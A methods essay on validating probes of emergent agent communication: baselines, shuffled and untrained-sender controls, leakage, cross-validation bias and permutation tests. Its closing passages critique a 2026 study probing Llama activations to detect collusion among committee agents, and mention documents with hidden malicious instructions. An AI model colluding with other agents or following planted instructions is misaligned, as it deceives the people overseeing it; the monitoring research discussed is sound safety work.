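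That is enough for the proposal, where the pool narrows the choice to "none" or "all" and the messages help decide between them. But if the meaning of B's symbols for its utilities changed with the pool, the probe would miss part of the code, so the 81% may understate what the messages and pool reveal together. Adding a hidden layer between the joined vectors and the classifiers would remove this limit.

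### When a message repeats the task inputs

Conversely, a probe can score high even when the messages add nothing to what the lamp already reveals. Suppose that the card is red in 80% of games with the lamp on and in 20% of games with the lamp off, and that the sender ignores the card, sending A when the lamp is on and B when it is off. A probe on the messages alone scores 80%, well above the 50% that a constant guess would get. But a probe on the lamp alone also scores 80%, and adding the message doesn't raise the score. The sender shows positive signalling because its messages depend on something it observes, but an observer who can see the lamp learns nothing new from them.

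Lowe and colleagues found this pattern in agents whose messages indicated their next moves but rarely affected the other player. Both players could see the full table of payoffs, and probes predicted a player's move about as well without its messages as with them, whether each player had two, four or eight moves. The payoffs already made the move predictable, so Lowe and colleagues conclude that the messages were redundant.

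A task can be designed so that its input-only baseline is known exactly. In the game Guess Number, from *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), the sender knows an eight-bit number, and the receiver knows *k* of the bits and has to name the whole number. Without messages, the receiver can be right at most once in 2<sup>8−*k*</sup> games. If it knows six bits, the limit is 25%, so messages can add at most 75 percentage points. If it knows all eight, the limit is 100%, so messages can't help, and the trained receivers barely used them in that condition.

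Whether a message is redundant also depends on what the probe can compute. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with its decrypted copy. Both contain enough information to identify the topic, but a simple classifier can identify it only from the decrypted copy. Similarly, a sender might calculate the best move from the payoffs and announce it, which would help a linear probe that cannot do the calculation but not a more capable probe that can. Running both baselines with a linear probe and a small network helps separate messages that add new facts from messages that present known facts in an easier form.

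### Which inputs belong in the baseline?

The strictness of an input-only baseline depends on which inputs the researcher gives it. Garg tested this on published probes of language models. One set of probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. A classifier given only counts of short word or character sequences from the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the activations had no clear advantage over the text. Garg points out that this doesn't prove the model lacks a representation of its users, because the conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes and left the probes almost no room to beat the text classifier.

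Some other published probes scored far above their baselines. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, reached 0.97, while a text classifier trained and tested in the same way scored 0.49. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a text classifier at predicting a model's decision about whether to intervene. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, probes on its activations did only slightly better than the classifier did on the prompt. Afterwards they did much better, which suggests that much of the information about the decision developed during the reasoning.

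A researcher who probes activations has to limit the baseline, because a model computes its activations from its input, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could compute anything they contain from the same input. Garg's example is Othello, where the moves fully determine the board. A classifier that knew who had placed each disc, but did not work out which discs had flipped, identified the state of 80% of squares, while one published linear probe scored 74%. Messages don't need this limit when the sender has private information. No classifier can calculate B's utilities from the pool, so the baseline can include everything an outside observer would know.

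When it isn't obvious which inputs the baseline should get, Garg recommends reporting a series of baselines, each with more inputs than the last, and choosing them before looking at the probe's scores. For the negotiation game, the series could start with a constant guess, then add the pool, then the number of turns and which agent accepted. The full probe should get the same inputs as the largest baseline, plus the symbols.

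## What do random and shuffled messages show that zeros do not?

Replacing a transcript with zeros removes its content, length and symbol frequencies, and leaves the probe with fewer varying inputs to overfit. Any of these changes can affect the score, so a gap between the full probe and the input-only baseline need not come from what the messages convey. Random and shuffled messages keep some of these properties, so researchers can use them to separate the effect of content from the other effects.

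The number of turns in the negotiation game could have such an effect. Suppose that B tends to accept early when it values little in the pool, because it then loses little by letting A keep everything. Short games would indicate low utilities for B, whatever symbols the agents sent. A probe could then beat the all-zero score using transcripts with the right number of turns but the same symbol throughout. Cao and colleagues did not test this possibility. It matters more for selfish pairs than for prosocial ones, because selfish games with the learned channel varied more in length (5.36 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 1.20) and the selfish pairs' scores on the utilities are low enough for a small leak to matter.

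Whether length is an artefact depends on what determines it. A negotiation usually ends when an agent accepts, which is a move in the game and not part of a message. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) studied senders that decide when to end a message. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others, and the most common inputs got the longest messages. A probe could therefore distinguish common inputs from rare ones by the number of symbols. Length is part of the code in this game, so subtracting the score of a control that preserves length would remove some of what was communicated.

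### Shuffled messages

The shuffled-message control pairs each game's task inputs and target variable with the transcript of another game. This removes only the link between each transcript and its own game. The set of transcripts stays the same, including their lengths, symbol frequencies and common combinations.

In the game with red and blue cards, the probe answers "red" for the 57 test messages that are A or B and "blue" for the other 43. If the researcher shuffles only the test messages, the probe should be right in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 51.4% overall, which is worse than the 60% expected from always answering "red". As with zeros, the researcher should retrain the probe, this time on shuffled messages. The retrained probe usually answers "red" for every symbol, since red cards are more common. Occasionally, D or another symbol happens to be paired with more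 blue cards than red ones in training, so the probe answers "blue" for it, which lowers the expected score from 60% to about 59%.

Overfitting causes the one-point drop, which grows with the number of distinct messages. With 50 equally common symbols, each would appear in only four training games, and a retrained probe would score about 53% on shuffled messages. If the real messages gave 60%, they would seem to add nothing over zeros, but seven points over shuffled messages. The comparison with shuffled messages is fairer because both probes have the same opportunity to overfit.

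Vectors create the same problem. A linear probe on a message of *d* numbers can generally fit any assignment of two labels to *d* + 1 training games, but not if the numbers are all zeros. With 64 numbers, as in the messages of the robot arms in CoLA, it could fit 65 games perfectly without learning anything that applies to new ones.

Chaabouni and colleagues used a shuffle to check their finding about message length. They randomly reassigned the messages to the inputs 100,000 times and calculated the mean length each time, giving more weight to common inputs. With alphabets of 5, 10 and 40 symbols, the mean for the real code was higher than in essentially all the shuffles. With an alphabet of 1,000 it was not, because nearly every message reached the 30-symbol limit.

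An ordinary shuffle doesn't control for the number of turns, because it moves each transcript's length to another game along with its symbols. Only the probe on real messages can then use the length, so subtracting the shuffled score attributes this advantage to the messages. A researcher can avoid this by swapping transcripts only between games with the same number of turns.

Shuffling needs a similar restriction when the data come from several pairs of agents. If a dataset mixed selfish and prosocial negotiators, the probe could use the selfish agents' fixed symbols as a sign that the accepted proposal was probably a copy of the pool. Swapping transcripts only within each pair preserves this clue, so it contributes to both scores.

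Shuffling may also have to be limited to games with matching task inputs. When the sender ignores the card and reports only the lamp, a probe on the messages alone scores 80%, and an ordinary shuffle reduces this to 50%. If the researcher swaps messages only between games with the same lamp setting, the score stays at 80%, which correctly shows that the messages add no information beyond the lamp setting. Giving both probes the lamp as an input has the same effect here, but might not be enough if the message restated the task inputs in a form the probe could use more easily.

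Shuffling can also mean rearranging the symbols inside each message. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) shuffles messages for its baselines so that the results are all unique. That condition makes sense only if the symbols within each message are rearranged, since reordering whole messages could not create duplicates. This control keeps each message's length and symbol counts and tests whether symbol order matters. In the code where AA or BB means red and AB or BA means blue, it could only change AB to BA or BA to AB, so the colour would remain perfectly decodable.

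### Random messages

A random-message control replaces the real messages with noise. For vectors, the noise often comes from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the real messages. This preserves the number of inputs and their scale, but not the shape of their distribution. Suppose one number in a message is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the matched noise falls below 0 or above 1 about 32% of the time. Real messages may also repeat exactly, while continuous noise practically never does. Noise is therefore easier to memorise and may exaggerate the harm from overfitting.

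For strings, the simplest noise is a series of symbols drawn with equal probability. Chaabouni and colleagues found that their trained senders used some symbols far more than others, so uniform noise would be a poor match. They built 25 control codes with the same mean length and symbol frequencies as the real code, but these didn't repeat one symbol many times in a row as often as the real messages did. In more than 97.5% of runs, the ten most common symbols all followed themselves more often than their frequencies would predict. Shuffling whole messages preserves this repetition even if nobody has noticed it, so it is the better default for a probe.

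### Untrained senders and random inputs

Shuffling and noise break the link between a message and its game. The untrained-sender control keeps that link but removes the learning, because the probe is trained on messages from a sender with random weights playing the same games. This sender still computes its messages from its input, so they may contain information that no agent has learned to send.

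The researcher can leave the whole sender untrained, or only the layer that produces messages. The second version is stricter if the rest of the network has learned useful features. Lowe and colleagues point out that even a random message layer can produce messages related to an agent's actions, because both come from the same features.

How the sender selects symbols also matters. Chaabouni and colleagues found that their untrained senders gave every symbol about the same probability. A sender that draws its symbols at random from such probabilities conveys almost nothing. If it always takes the most probable symbol instead, tiny differences between the probabilities decide the message, and the same input always produces the same message. A probe could then find a lot of information in the messages.

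Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, used untrained agents as a baseline for translating messages about photographs into English. The translation system learned from separate collections of messages and captions, which were not matched to each other. They measured how well each translation fitted its photograph with CLIP, a model that compares text with images. Human captions scored 0.29, translations from trained agents scored between 0.176 and 0.191, depending on the game, and translations from untrained agents scored 0.151. The best trained agents therefore covered only about 29% of the distance between the untrained baseline and the human captions, although their score was about two-thirds of the captions' score.

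The untrained pairs also did slightly better than guessing in the game itself. With ten photographs to choose from, they picked the right one 13.55% of the time, compared with 71% to 80% for trained pairs.

Training changes the variety of messages as well as their content, so a comparison with untrained agents does not isolate the effect of content. The untrained senders used all 64 available symbols, while the trained ones used 56% to 73% of them. Message entropy, a measure of variety, was 14.3 without training and 6.8 to 9.3 with it. Some of the difference in translation quality could come from this difference in variety.

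Length can differ even more. With an alphabet of five symbols, Chaabouni and colleagues' trained senders averaged about 27 symbols per message, while random typing, which closely matched their untrained senders, averaged 7.6. A shuffled control uses the trained sender's own messages, so it avoids both differences.

A researcher can also keep the trained sender and randomise its inputs. The messages then retain the sender's habits, such as its favourite symbols, but have no connection to the real game. If the inputs are pure noise, the sender may produce messages that it would never send in a real game. (Trained agents can sometimes communicate successfully about noise, which raises a separate question about what their messages mean.)

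Randomising only the hidden part of the input keeps the messages more realistic. In the negotiation game, the researcher could replay each game with the same pool but new utilities for B, then train the probe to predict B's original utilities. B's messages would depend on the pool as usual but contain no information about the target. Swapping transcripts between games with the same pool has much the same effect, but requires enough games for each of the 216 possible pools.

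The table compares these controls when the researcher retrains the probe for each one and keeps the real task inputs. A control catches an artefact if the artefact changes the control's score and the full probe's score by the same amount, so that subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

| Control | Artefact caught | Artefact missed |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, fixed length | Success due to the task inputs | Clues in the length, overfitting to messages |
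| One repeated symbol, real length | Clues in the length | Overfitting to varied messages |
| Transcripts shuffled across all games | Overfitting to realistic messages | Clues in the length or the identity of the pair |
| Transcripts shuffled within the same length, pair and task inputs | Those clues, and task inputs restated in an easier form | Information that an untrained sender would also pass on |
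| Noise with matched mean and variance | Overfitting to extra numbers | Effects of clusters and repeated messages |
| Random symbols, real length | Clues in the length, overfitting to extra symbols | Effects of symbol frequencies (unless matched) and of repetition |
| Untrained sender | Information passed on without learning | Effects of training on length and variety |
| Noise inputs to a trained sender | Overfitting to the sender's habitual messages | Effects of unusual messages in response to unfamiliar inputs |

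The names papers give their controls can be misleading. The "random baseline" of Cao and colleagues consists of zeros, but the term means newly drawn random messages in *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* and a shuffle in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. Levy and colleagues call their untrained agents the "baseline" and use "Random" for a game in which trained agents choose between randomly selected photographs.

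### Agents that search a building

A control for one result may not cover another result from the same study. In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues trained two agents to find coloured cylinders in realistic 3D interiors. The navigator moves around and receives the view in front of it and the colour to look for, which is one of eight. The oracle cannot move, but has a map that shows the cylinders and the navigator's position. They exchange two rounds of messages at every step.

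In one version of the channel, each message was a pair of real numbers. Linear probes on these messages gave the following results:

| Message | Target variable | Accuracy | Reported chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator's first | Colour of the goal, out of eight | 69.7% | None |
| Oracle's second | Angle between the navigator's heading and the goal, in four ranges | 58% | 25% |
| Oracle's first | Direction of the goal, in eight ranges | 51% | 12.5% |

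The chance levels are correct only if the goal falls in each range equally often. This is doubtful, because the goal is usually somewhere ahead of a navigator moving toward it. Always predicting "ahead" might therefore score above 25%, and retraining the probe on shuffled messages would show by how much.

In the other version, each message gave probabilities for two words, which Patel and colleagues sorted into three symbols. They then reversed the task, using random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) to predict the symbols from facts about the goal. The classifier predicted the navigator's first symbol from the goal's colour with almost 100% accuracy. It predicted the oracle's first symbol from the goal's position with 83% accuracy, and the oracle's second symbol with 89%.

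The result for colour shows how much the direction of prediction matters. The navigator sent one symbol for red, white and black goals and another for the remaining five colours, so a classifier that predicts the symbol from the colour scores nearly 100%. A probe that predicts the colour from the symbol could at best pick one colour from each group. If all eight colours were equally common, it would be right 25% of the time.

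Patel and colleagues used random messages to test navigation, not the probes. They replaced the pairs of numbers with normally distributed noise of the same mean and variance, and the word probabilities with random ones that summed to one. In the task with three goals, navigators found 63% of the goals with real pairs of numbers and 28% with noise. With word probabilities, the figures were 70% and 24%. A navigator without an oracle found 26%, so random messages were about as useful as none. This is good evidence that the real messages helped the navigator, but it doesn't show what the probes would have scored on noise.

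### Message purity

Message purity is the accuracy of a lookup table that assigns each message the most common label among its inputs:

purity = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*m*</sub> max<sub>*y*</sub> *n*(*m*, *y*)

where *N* is the number of images and *n*(*m*, *y*) is the number of images with label *y* for which the sender emits message *m*. The calculation uses the same images to build the table and to score it. In the card game, it would give the probe's 82.5% on the training games, not its 77% on the test games.

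If every image has its own message, purity is 100% whatever the messages mean. A sender could number the images in random order and get a perfect score. Purity is also inflated, though less so, when each message covers only a few images. With ten equally common digits and messages assigned at random, purity would average 55% if each message covered two images, and 43% if it covered three.

The digit experiment in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* measured purity on 5,440 images. Agents that had to reconstruct the image used 2,524 distinct messages on average, or about one for every two images, while agents that had to pick the image out of a pool used 402. Part of the reconstruction agents' almost perfect purity must therefore come from the number of messages they used.

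The paper's random baseline accounts for this. It reassigns the images to messages at random while keeping the number of images per message the same, so it is a shuffled-message control and involves no random agents. The largest gain in purity over this baseline came from a third group, which played the picking game with pools where all the other images showed a different digit from the target.

A second measure, message variance, is the average spread of the images that share a message, based on a neural network's representation of each image. Lower values mean that images with the same message are more alike.

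| Agents' task | Distinct messages | Variance, real messages | Variance, shuffled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 2,524 | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| Pick the image | 402 | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| Pick the image among other digits | 287 | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

The differences between the shuffled values come almost entirely from the number of messages. If *V* is the total variance of the images and *M* is the number of distinct messages, then random assignment should give

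*V*(1 − *M*/*N*)

All three shuffled values fit this formula with *V* between 1,920 and 1,927. For the reconstruction agents, random assignment alone would remove 46% of the variance, while their real code removed about 81%. Their advantage over the picking agents remains after controlling for this, but comparing 372 directly with 1,226 would exaggerate it.

Levy and colleagues apply the same lookup method to photographs that each contain one labelled concept. Their classifier predicts the most common concept for each message. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of cases found, was 0.643 across 12 categories. For 67% of messages, more than half of the images belonged to a single broad class, such as animals. For 23% of messages, more than 90% of the images did.

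They take these results as evidence that the messages describe concepts, but they report no shuffled or untrained baseline for the classifier. The percentages are hard to interpret without one, because any message the sender used for only one image would count as entirely specific to one class.

Another measure in their paper, adjusted mutual information, includes the correction in its formula:

AMI = (*I*(*U*; *V*) − E[*I*]) / (max(*H*(*U*), *H*(*V*)) − E[*I*])

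Here *U* is the message, *V* is the concept, *I* is their mutual information and *H* is entropy. E[*I*] is the mutual information expected if the images were assigned to messages at random. If every image has its own message, any reassignment gives the same mutual information, so the numerator and the AMI are both 0, while purity would be 100%.

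## How should the data be split, and how certain is the score?

When games are scarce, a single large test set leaves too few for training, and a small one gives a noisy score. K-fold cross-validation avoids this problem by splitting the games into k parts, or folds, and testing on each fold a probe trained on the others. Cao and colleagues used ten folds. With 1,000 games, each of the ten probes trains on 900 and predicts the other 100, and the reported accuracy is the average.

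As Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018) point out in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, that average estimates how well the training method does on average with that amount of data. It doesn't describe any one of the ten probes. A final probe trained on all 1,000 games will probably do slightly better, since more data usually helps.

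### When the probe recognises the episode

Cross-validation gives a fair score only if the test games are as new to the probe as the games the researcher wants to make a claim about. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collect, sample or process the data. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of it in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and consider this a lower bound.

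Messages are prone to leakage because agents often send one at every step of an episode. Suppose a sender guides a receiver through a building to a goal, and a researcher records 40 episodes of ten steps each. The target variable is the goal's colour, which is red in 20 episodes and blue in the other 20, and never changes during an episode. The sender ignores the colour and sends a code for the building at every step. Each episode has a different building and therefore a different code.

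If the researcher assigns the 400 steps to ten folds at random, with 20 red and 20 blue steps in each, a typical test step has about eight other steps from its own episode in the training data. A probe that memorises which colour went with each code will be right almost every time, although the messages contain nothing about colour.

A grouped split keeps all the steps of an episode in the same fold. With two red and two blue episodes per fold, none of the codes in the test data appear in the training data, so the probe can do no better than chance. The table shows the expected accuracy for this probe and for three controls, each with retraining.

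| Input to the probe | Steps split at random | Whole episodes kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages | 100% | 50% |
| Zeros | 50% | 50% |
| Messages shuffled one step at a time | about 50% | about 50% |
| Whole transcripts swapped between episodes | 100% | 50% |

Under the random split, the probe can memorise the codes that identify the episodes. Swapping whole transcripts between episodes reveals this problem, because each episode gets the wrong building's code but the code is still the same at every step, so the probe can memorise it just as easily. Replacing the messages with zeros or shuffling them in the ordinary way doesn't reveal it, because both remove the identifying codes.

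The example adapts one about diagnosing Parkinson's disease from walking speed, given by Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. They also measured the effect in real phone-sensor recordings of people sitting, walking and climbing stairs. With the recordings split at random, a classifier misidentified about 2% of activities, even with data from only two people. When the classifier was tested on people absent from training, the error was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with thirty. The random split therefore exaggerated accuracy most when there were few people for the classifier to recognise.

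The risk also depends on how much a probe can memorise. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* trained its linear probes on three-quarters of the steps from 1,000 episodes, apparently without keeping each episode's steps on the same side of the split. However, a linear classifier with two numbers as input has little capacity to memorise 1,000 episodes.

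*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* criticises grouped splits because splitting by identity makes the split depend on the data, so the training and test sets may no longer follow the same distribution. This is a real problem when groups are few and varied. If only one of the 40 buildings has stairs, the training data contains no stairs when that building is held out for testing. The probe then can't learn what the sender does on stairs, and the score will be too low for a claim about buildings in general. Recording more episodes reduces this problem. A random split would only hide it, because the probe would do well on the stairs by recognising the building.

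### Repeated pools, copied games and tuned settings

The negotiation game has only 216 possible item pools, so test pools will often appear in training too. If a researcher records 1,280 games and uses ten folds, about 99.5% of test games will share a pool with a training game. With 128 games, about 41% will.

Whether this repetition is leakage depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. New games under the same rules will reuse the same 216 pools, so the repetition is harmless if the claim is about such games. It also doesn't directly reveal the utilities to the probe, since each game draws new ones. But if the claim is that the probe can decode B's messages for pools it has never encountered, all games with the same pool must stay in one fold.

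Copied games are a clearer problem. At test time, the agents in the study by Cao and colleagues always take their most probable action, so replaying a game with the same pool, utilities and turn limit produces the same transcript. If a researcher records a fixed list of games twice, a random split will put copies of many games in both the training and test sets. Repeated transcripts from different games don't raise the same problem, because a sender that uses the same string whenever cherries are valuable has a code that the probe should learn.

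Partial copies are harder to spot. In an experiment with a community of agents, Cao and colleagues played each test game with every pairing of a fixed agent and a prosocial partner. When A is the fixed agent and is not told its partner's identity, its first message depends only on the pool and its own utilities, so the message is the same in every version of the game. A probe for A's utilities trained on all the pairings together could memorise that message and the correct answer. Keeping every version of a game in the same fold prevents the probe from being tested on a game it has memorised.

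The researcher can also leak information by using the test folds to choose the probe's settings. Suppose ten versions of a probe, with different sizes or learning rates, all have a true accuracy of 20%. Their scores on 128 games will vary by chance, and if they vary independently, the best score will average about 25%. In practice the scores are correlated because the probes share the same games, so the overestimate is smaller. According to Tsamardinos and colleagues, the bias in one common measure of performance is often between 5% and 10% with fewer than 100 samples.

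Nested cross-validation removes this bias. For each test fold, the researcher runs a second cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the settings, then trains a probe with those settings and tests it once. Ten folds and ten versions of the probe require roughly a thousand training runs, which is practical when each takes seconds. In the simulations in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, classifiers trained on pure noise scored at chance under nested cross-validation, whatever the sample size. They beat chance only under methods that mixed training and test data.

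### Why baselines need the same folds

A baseline can be compared with the full probe only if both use the same split. Suppose the probe in the building example also receives a floor plan. The plan identifies the episode just as well as the message does, so under a random split the full probe and the input-only baseline both score 100%, which correctly indicates that the messages add nothing. If the researcher kept the full probe's score from the random split but took the baseline from a grouped split, the baseline would score 50%, and the messages would appear to add 50 points.

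Even the score for guessing the most common label depends on the folds. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe a data set of 50 red and 50 blue samples, in which the researcher leaves out one sample at a time for testing. When a red sample is left out, the training data have 49 red and 50 blue samples, so the method wrongly guesses blue. It likewise guesses red for every blue sample, so it scores 0% rather than 50%.

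The collapse happens only when the labels are exactly balanced. With 51 red and 49 blue samples, red remains the most common label whichever sample is left out, and the score is 51%. But researchers often balance their labels deliberately, and larger folds reduce the effect without removing it. If they divide the 50 red and 50 blue samples at random into ten folds of ten, guessing the more common training label scores about 38% on average, because a fold with more red samples leaves more blue ones for training. A probe that scored 45% in these folds would beat that baseline, although it would look worse than chance if compared with 50%.

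This also happens with real classifiers. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) tested several on random data and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing should give 0.5, but logistic regression, a linear classifier, averaged 0.23. Leaving out a positive example slightly lowers the share of positives in the training data, and a classifier that has found no useful pattern predicts close to that share. Positive examples therefore tend to get lower predictions than negative ones. Random forests, whose predictions stayed less close to the share of positives, scored 0.48.

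Stratification, which gives every fold the same proportion of each label, removes the bias when each label's samples divide evenly among the folds. When they don't, Austin and colleagues suggest removing one randomly chosen training sample with the opposite label to the one left out. In the balanced example, every training set would then have 49 red and 49 blue samples.

### How far off could the score be?

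If a probe is right in a share *p* of *n* independent test games, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary with a new set of test games. For an accuracy of 20%, it is 3.5 percentage points with 128 games and 1.1 points with 1,280.

The difference matters for the prosocial A. Cao and colleagues' probe predicted A's utilities with 26% accuracy, compared with 20% for the all-zero baseline. If the two scores came from separate sets of 128 games, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points, and chance could easily produce a 6-point gap. With 1,280 games each, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. Scoring both on the same games, or averaging over three item types, could reduce these errors, depending on how the mistakes are correlated. Cao and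 colleagues report neither error bars nor a sample size for the probe, so readers can't tell from their table whether the 6-point gap is likely to be chance. The 81% for B would be far above 20% with either sample size.

Steps within an episode count for less than independent games. If each episode has *m* steps and the correlation between two steps' errors is *ρ*, then *n* steps contain about as much evidence as

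*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With ten steps per episode and a correlation of 0.5, 4,000 steps are worth only about 727. If the errors within an episode are perfectly correlated, they are worth 400, the number of episodes.

Cross-validation adds a further difficulty. With ten folds, any two of the probes share eight-ninths of their training data, so an unusual group of games can push most of the probes toward the same mistakes. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, break the variance of the cross-validated score into three parts:

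Var = *σ*²/*n* + ((*m* − 1)/*n*)*ω* + ((*n* − *m*)/*n*)*γ*

Here *n* is the number of games and *m* is the number in each fold. *σ*² is the variance of the error on one game, *ω* is the covariance between errors in the same fold, and *γ* is the covariance between errors in different folds. The standard error formula above includes only *σ*²/*n*.

Researchers often estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the ten fold scores instead. By the formula, this estimate misses the true variance by exactly *γ*, and even a small *γ* can matter. With 1,000 games, ten folds and an accuracy of 20%, *σ*² is 0.16. If *γ* is a thousandth of *σ*² and *ω* is zero, the spread between folds gives a standard error of 1.2 points, but the true value is 1.7.

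Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula can correct this in every case. An unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted combination of squares and products of the errors, and its expected value would include the square of the average error multiplied by the sum of the weights. The weights would have to add up to zero to cancel that term and to one to match the three parts of the variance, which is impossible. Repeating the cross-validation with different folds doesn't help, because it reuses the same games. In simulations with outliers in the data, *γ* contributed about as much to the variance as *σ*² did, even with up to 20 training examples per parameter.

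Researchers who study frozen agents can usually avoid this problem by collecting more data. Medical researchers use cross-validation because patients are scarce, but simulated agents can easily play another 10,000 games. With a large separate test set, the simple formula gives the right standard error for that particular probe. Cross-validation is worth its complications mainly when only an old log survives or when each game takes a lot of time or money to run, as with large language models or robots.

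### The permutation test

A permutation test asks how often a probe would score this well if the messages had no connection to the target. It extends the shuffled-message control from one shuffle to many, and Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, note that biologists have long used it for classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Run the complete procedure on the real data, including any choice of settings, and record the score.
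2. Shuffle the target values between games, leaving the messages in place.
3. Repeat the complete procedure on the shuffled data with the same folding method, retraining every probe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999 times, to see which scores arise by chance.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

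If 40 of 999 shuffles scored 26% or higher, the p-value would be 41/1,000, or 0.041. The test needs no formula for the variance, because the shuffled scores also come from overlapping training sets and are subject to the same overfitting and below-chance effects. But the test only shows whether there is any connection, and gives no margin of error for the score.

The unit of shuffling should match the structure of the data. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes exchanging whole blocks of observations from exchanging observations within a block. In the building example, the colour is fixed for each episode, so the researcher should shuffle colours between whole episodes. Under the random split of steps, almost every such shuffle would also give 100%, so the real score would be unremarkable. Shuffling the 400 colour labels individually would instead give scores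 near 50% and make the real score look highly significant.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used whole-block shuffles to test classifiers for Parkinson's disease. They gave each person one random diagnosis for all of their recordings, then split the recordings at random. With voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled scores centred on an AUROC of 0.95. The score with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so the classifier was mostly recognising voices. With recordings of people tapping on a phone, the score with the true diagnoses was near the top of the shuffled range, suggesting the classifier had also learned something about the disease.

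Shuffling within groups is useful when the task inputs already predict part of the target. In the negotiation game, an unrestricted shuffle would break the accepted proposal's link with the pool as well as with the messages. A probe that only copied the pool could then beat every shuffle. Exchanging proposals only between games with the same pool preserves the link with the pool, so the test isolates what the messages add. If several steps belong to the same episode, the researcher would also have to keep them together when shuffling.

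Each restriction leaves fewer possible shuffles. With 128 negotiation games, about 55% would have a pool that no other game shares, so their proposals could not be shuffled. With six episodes, three red and three blue, there are only 20 ways to assign the colours, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. *Multi-level block permutation* describes this loss of power as unavoidable, though it should be small in large data sets.

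### New games, new training runs and new scenarios

How to split the data also depends on how far the researcher wants the result to apply. Saeb and colleagues make this point about medicine, where predicting a known patient's future, diagnosing a new patient and moving to a new hospital each require a different split. Claims about messages differ in a similar way:

| Claim | How to split the data | What counts as one observation |
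|---|---|---|
| The probe can decode new games by these agents | Keep whole games or episodes together | A game or episode |
| Agents trained this way develop informative messages | Train and test a separate probe for each training run | A training run |
| The probe still works in new kinds of situation | Hold out whole scenarios | A scenario |

The claim about training runs needs a separate probe for each run because codes differ between pairs of agents. Suppose five runs give accuracies of 95%, 92%, 88%, 70% and 60% for B's utilities, each measured on 1,280 games. The average is 81%, with a standard error across runs of 6.8 points, although each score is accurate to about one point. Training more pairs would reduce that standard error, but recording more games would hardly change it.

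An average can also hide qualitative differences between runs. If the probe recovered A's utilities with 80% accuracy in one run out of ten and 20% in the others, the average would be 26%, the figure in the negotiation study. A would then be communicating its utilities in only a small share of pairs, rather than revealing a little in every pair. Cao and colleagues trained 20 pairs for their reward results but don't state how many pairs the probe scores cover.

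A 2026 experiment on collusion between language-model agents tested a probe on new scenarios. The probe used activations instead of messages, but the problem of splitting the data is the same. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, 200 prompts that placed it on a committee, such as one on medical ethics. The prompts formed 100 pairs. Both prompts in a pair had the same scenario, but one instructed the model to act honestly and the other to collude. Linear probes then classified the prompts as honest or collusive from the activations at the last token.

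With stratified cross-validation, which could put prompts from one scenario in both the training and test data, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.66 across nine layers. When the researchers held out one whole scenario at a time, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.63 and was lower in eight of the nine layers. The best layer's AUROC fell from 0.656 to 0.625. The researchers concluded that the probe had found no reliable signal of collusion that carried over between scenarios.

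The evidence that the split caused the drop is weak. Each held-out scenario had only four prompts, so its AUROC could take just five values, and the standard deviation between scenarios was about 0.33 or more. With 50 scenarios, this gives a standard error of roughly 0.05, about as large as the biggest drop. The nine layers aren't independent tests, because they all processed the same prompts. The two figures could also differ even for the same predictions, because one ranks prompts from all scenarios together and the other ranks them within each scenario and averages the results. The low scores are more informative than the drop, because the probe did poorly under both splits.

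Even a higher score would not have shown what the probe had detected. A prompt counted as collusion if it contained the instruction to collude, whether or not the model then colluded. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could clearly separate the two kinds of prompt, mainly because the collusion instructions named the option the model was told to push for. Splitting the data differently cannot remove such a clue if it occurs in every scenario.

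For their next experiment, the researchers distinguish construction labels, which record what they built into an example, from behavioural labels, which record what the system did. For example, a document might contain a hidden malicious instruction that the agents could follow or ignore. A probe for the construction label could detect the instruction in both cases, and would then raise an alarm even when the agents had ignored it. In the negotiation game, the utilities are construction labels because the game assigns them before the agents act, while the accepted proposal is a behavioural label.

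## How much information does a probe score stand for?

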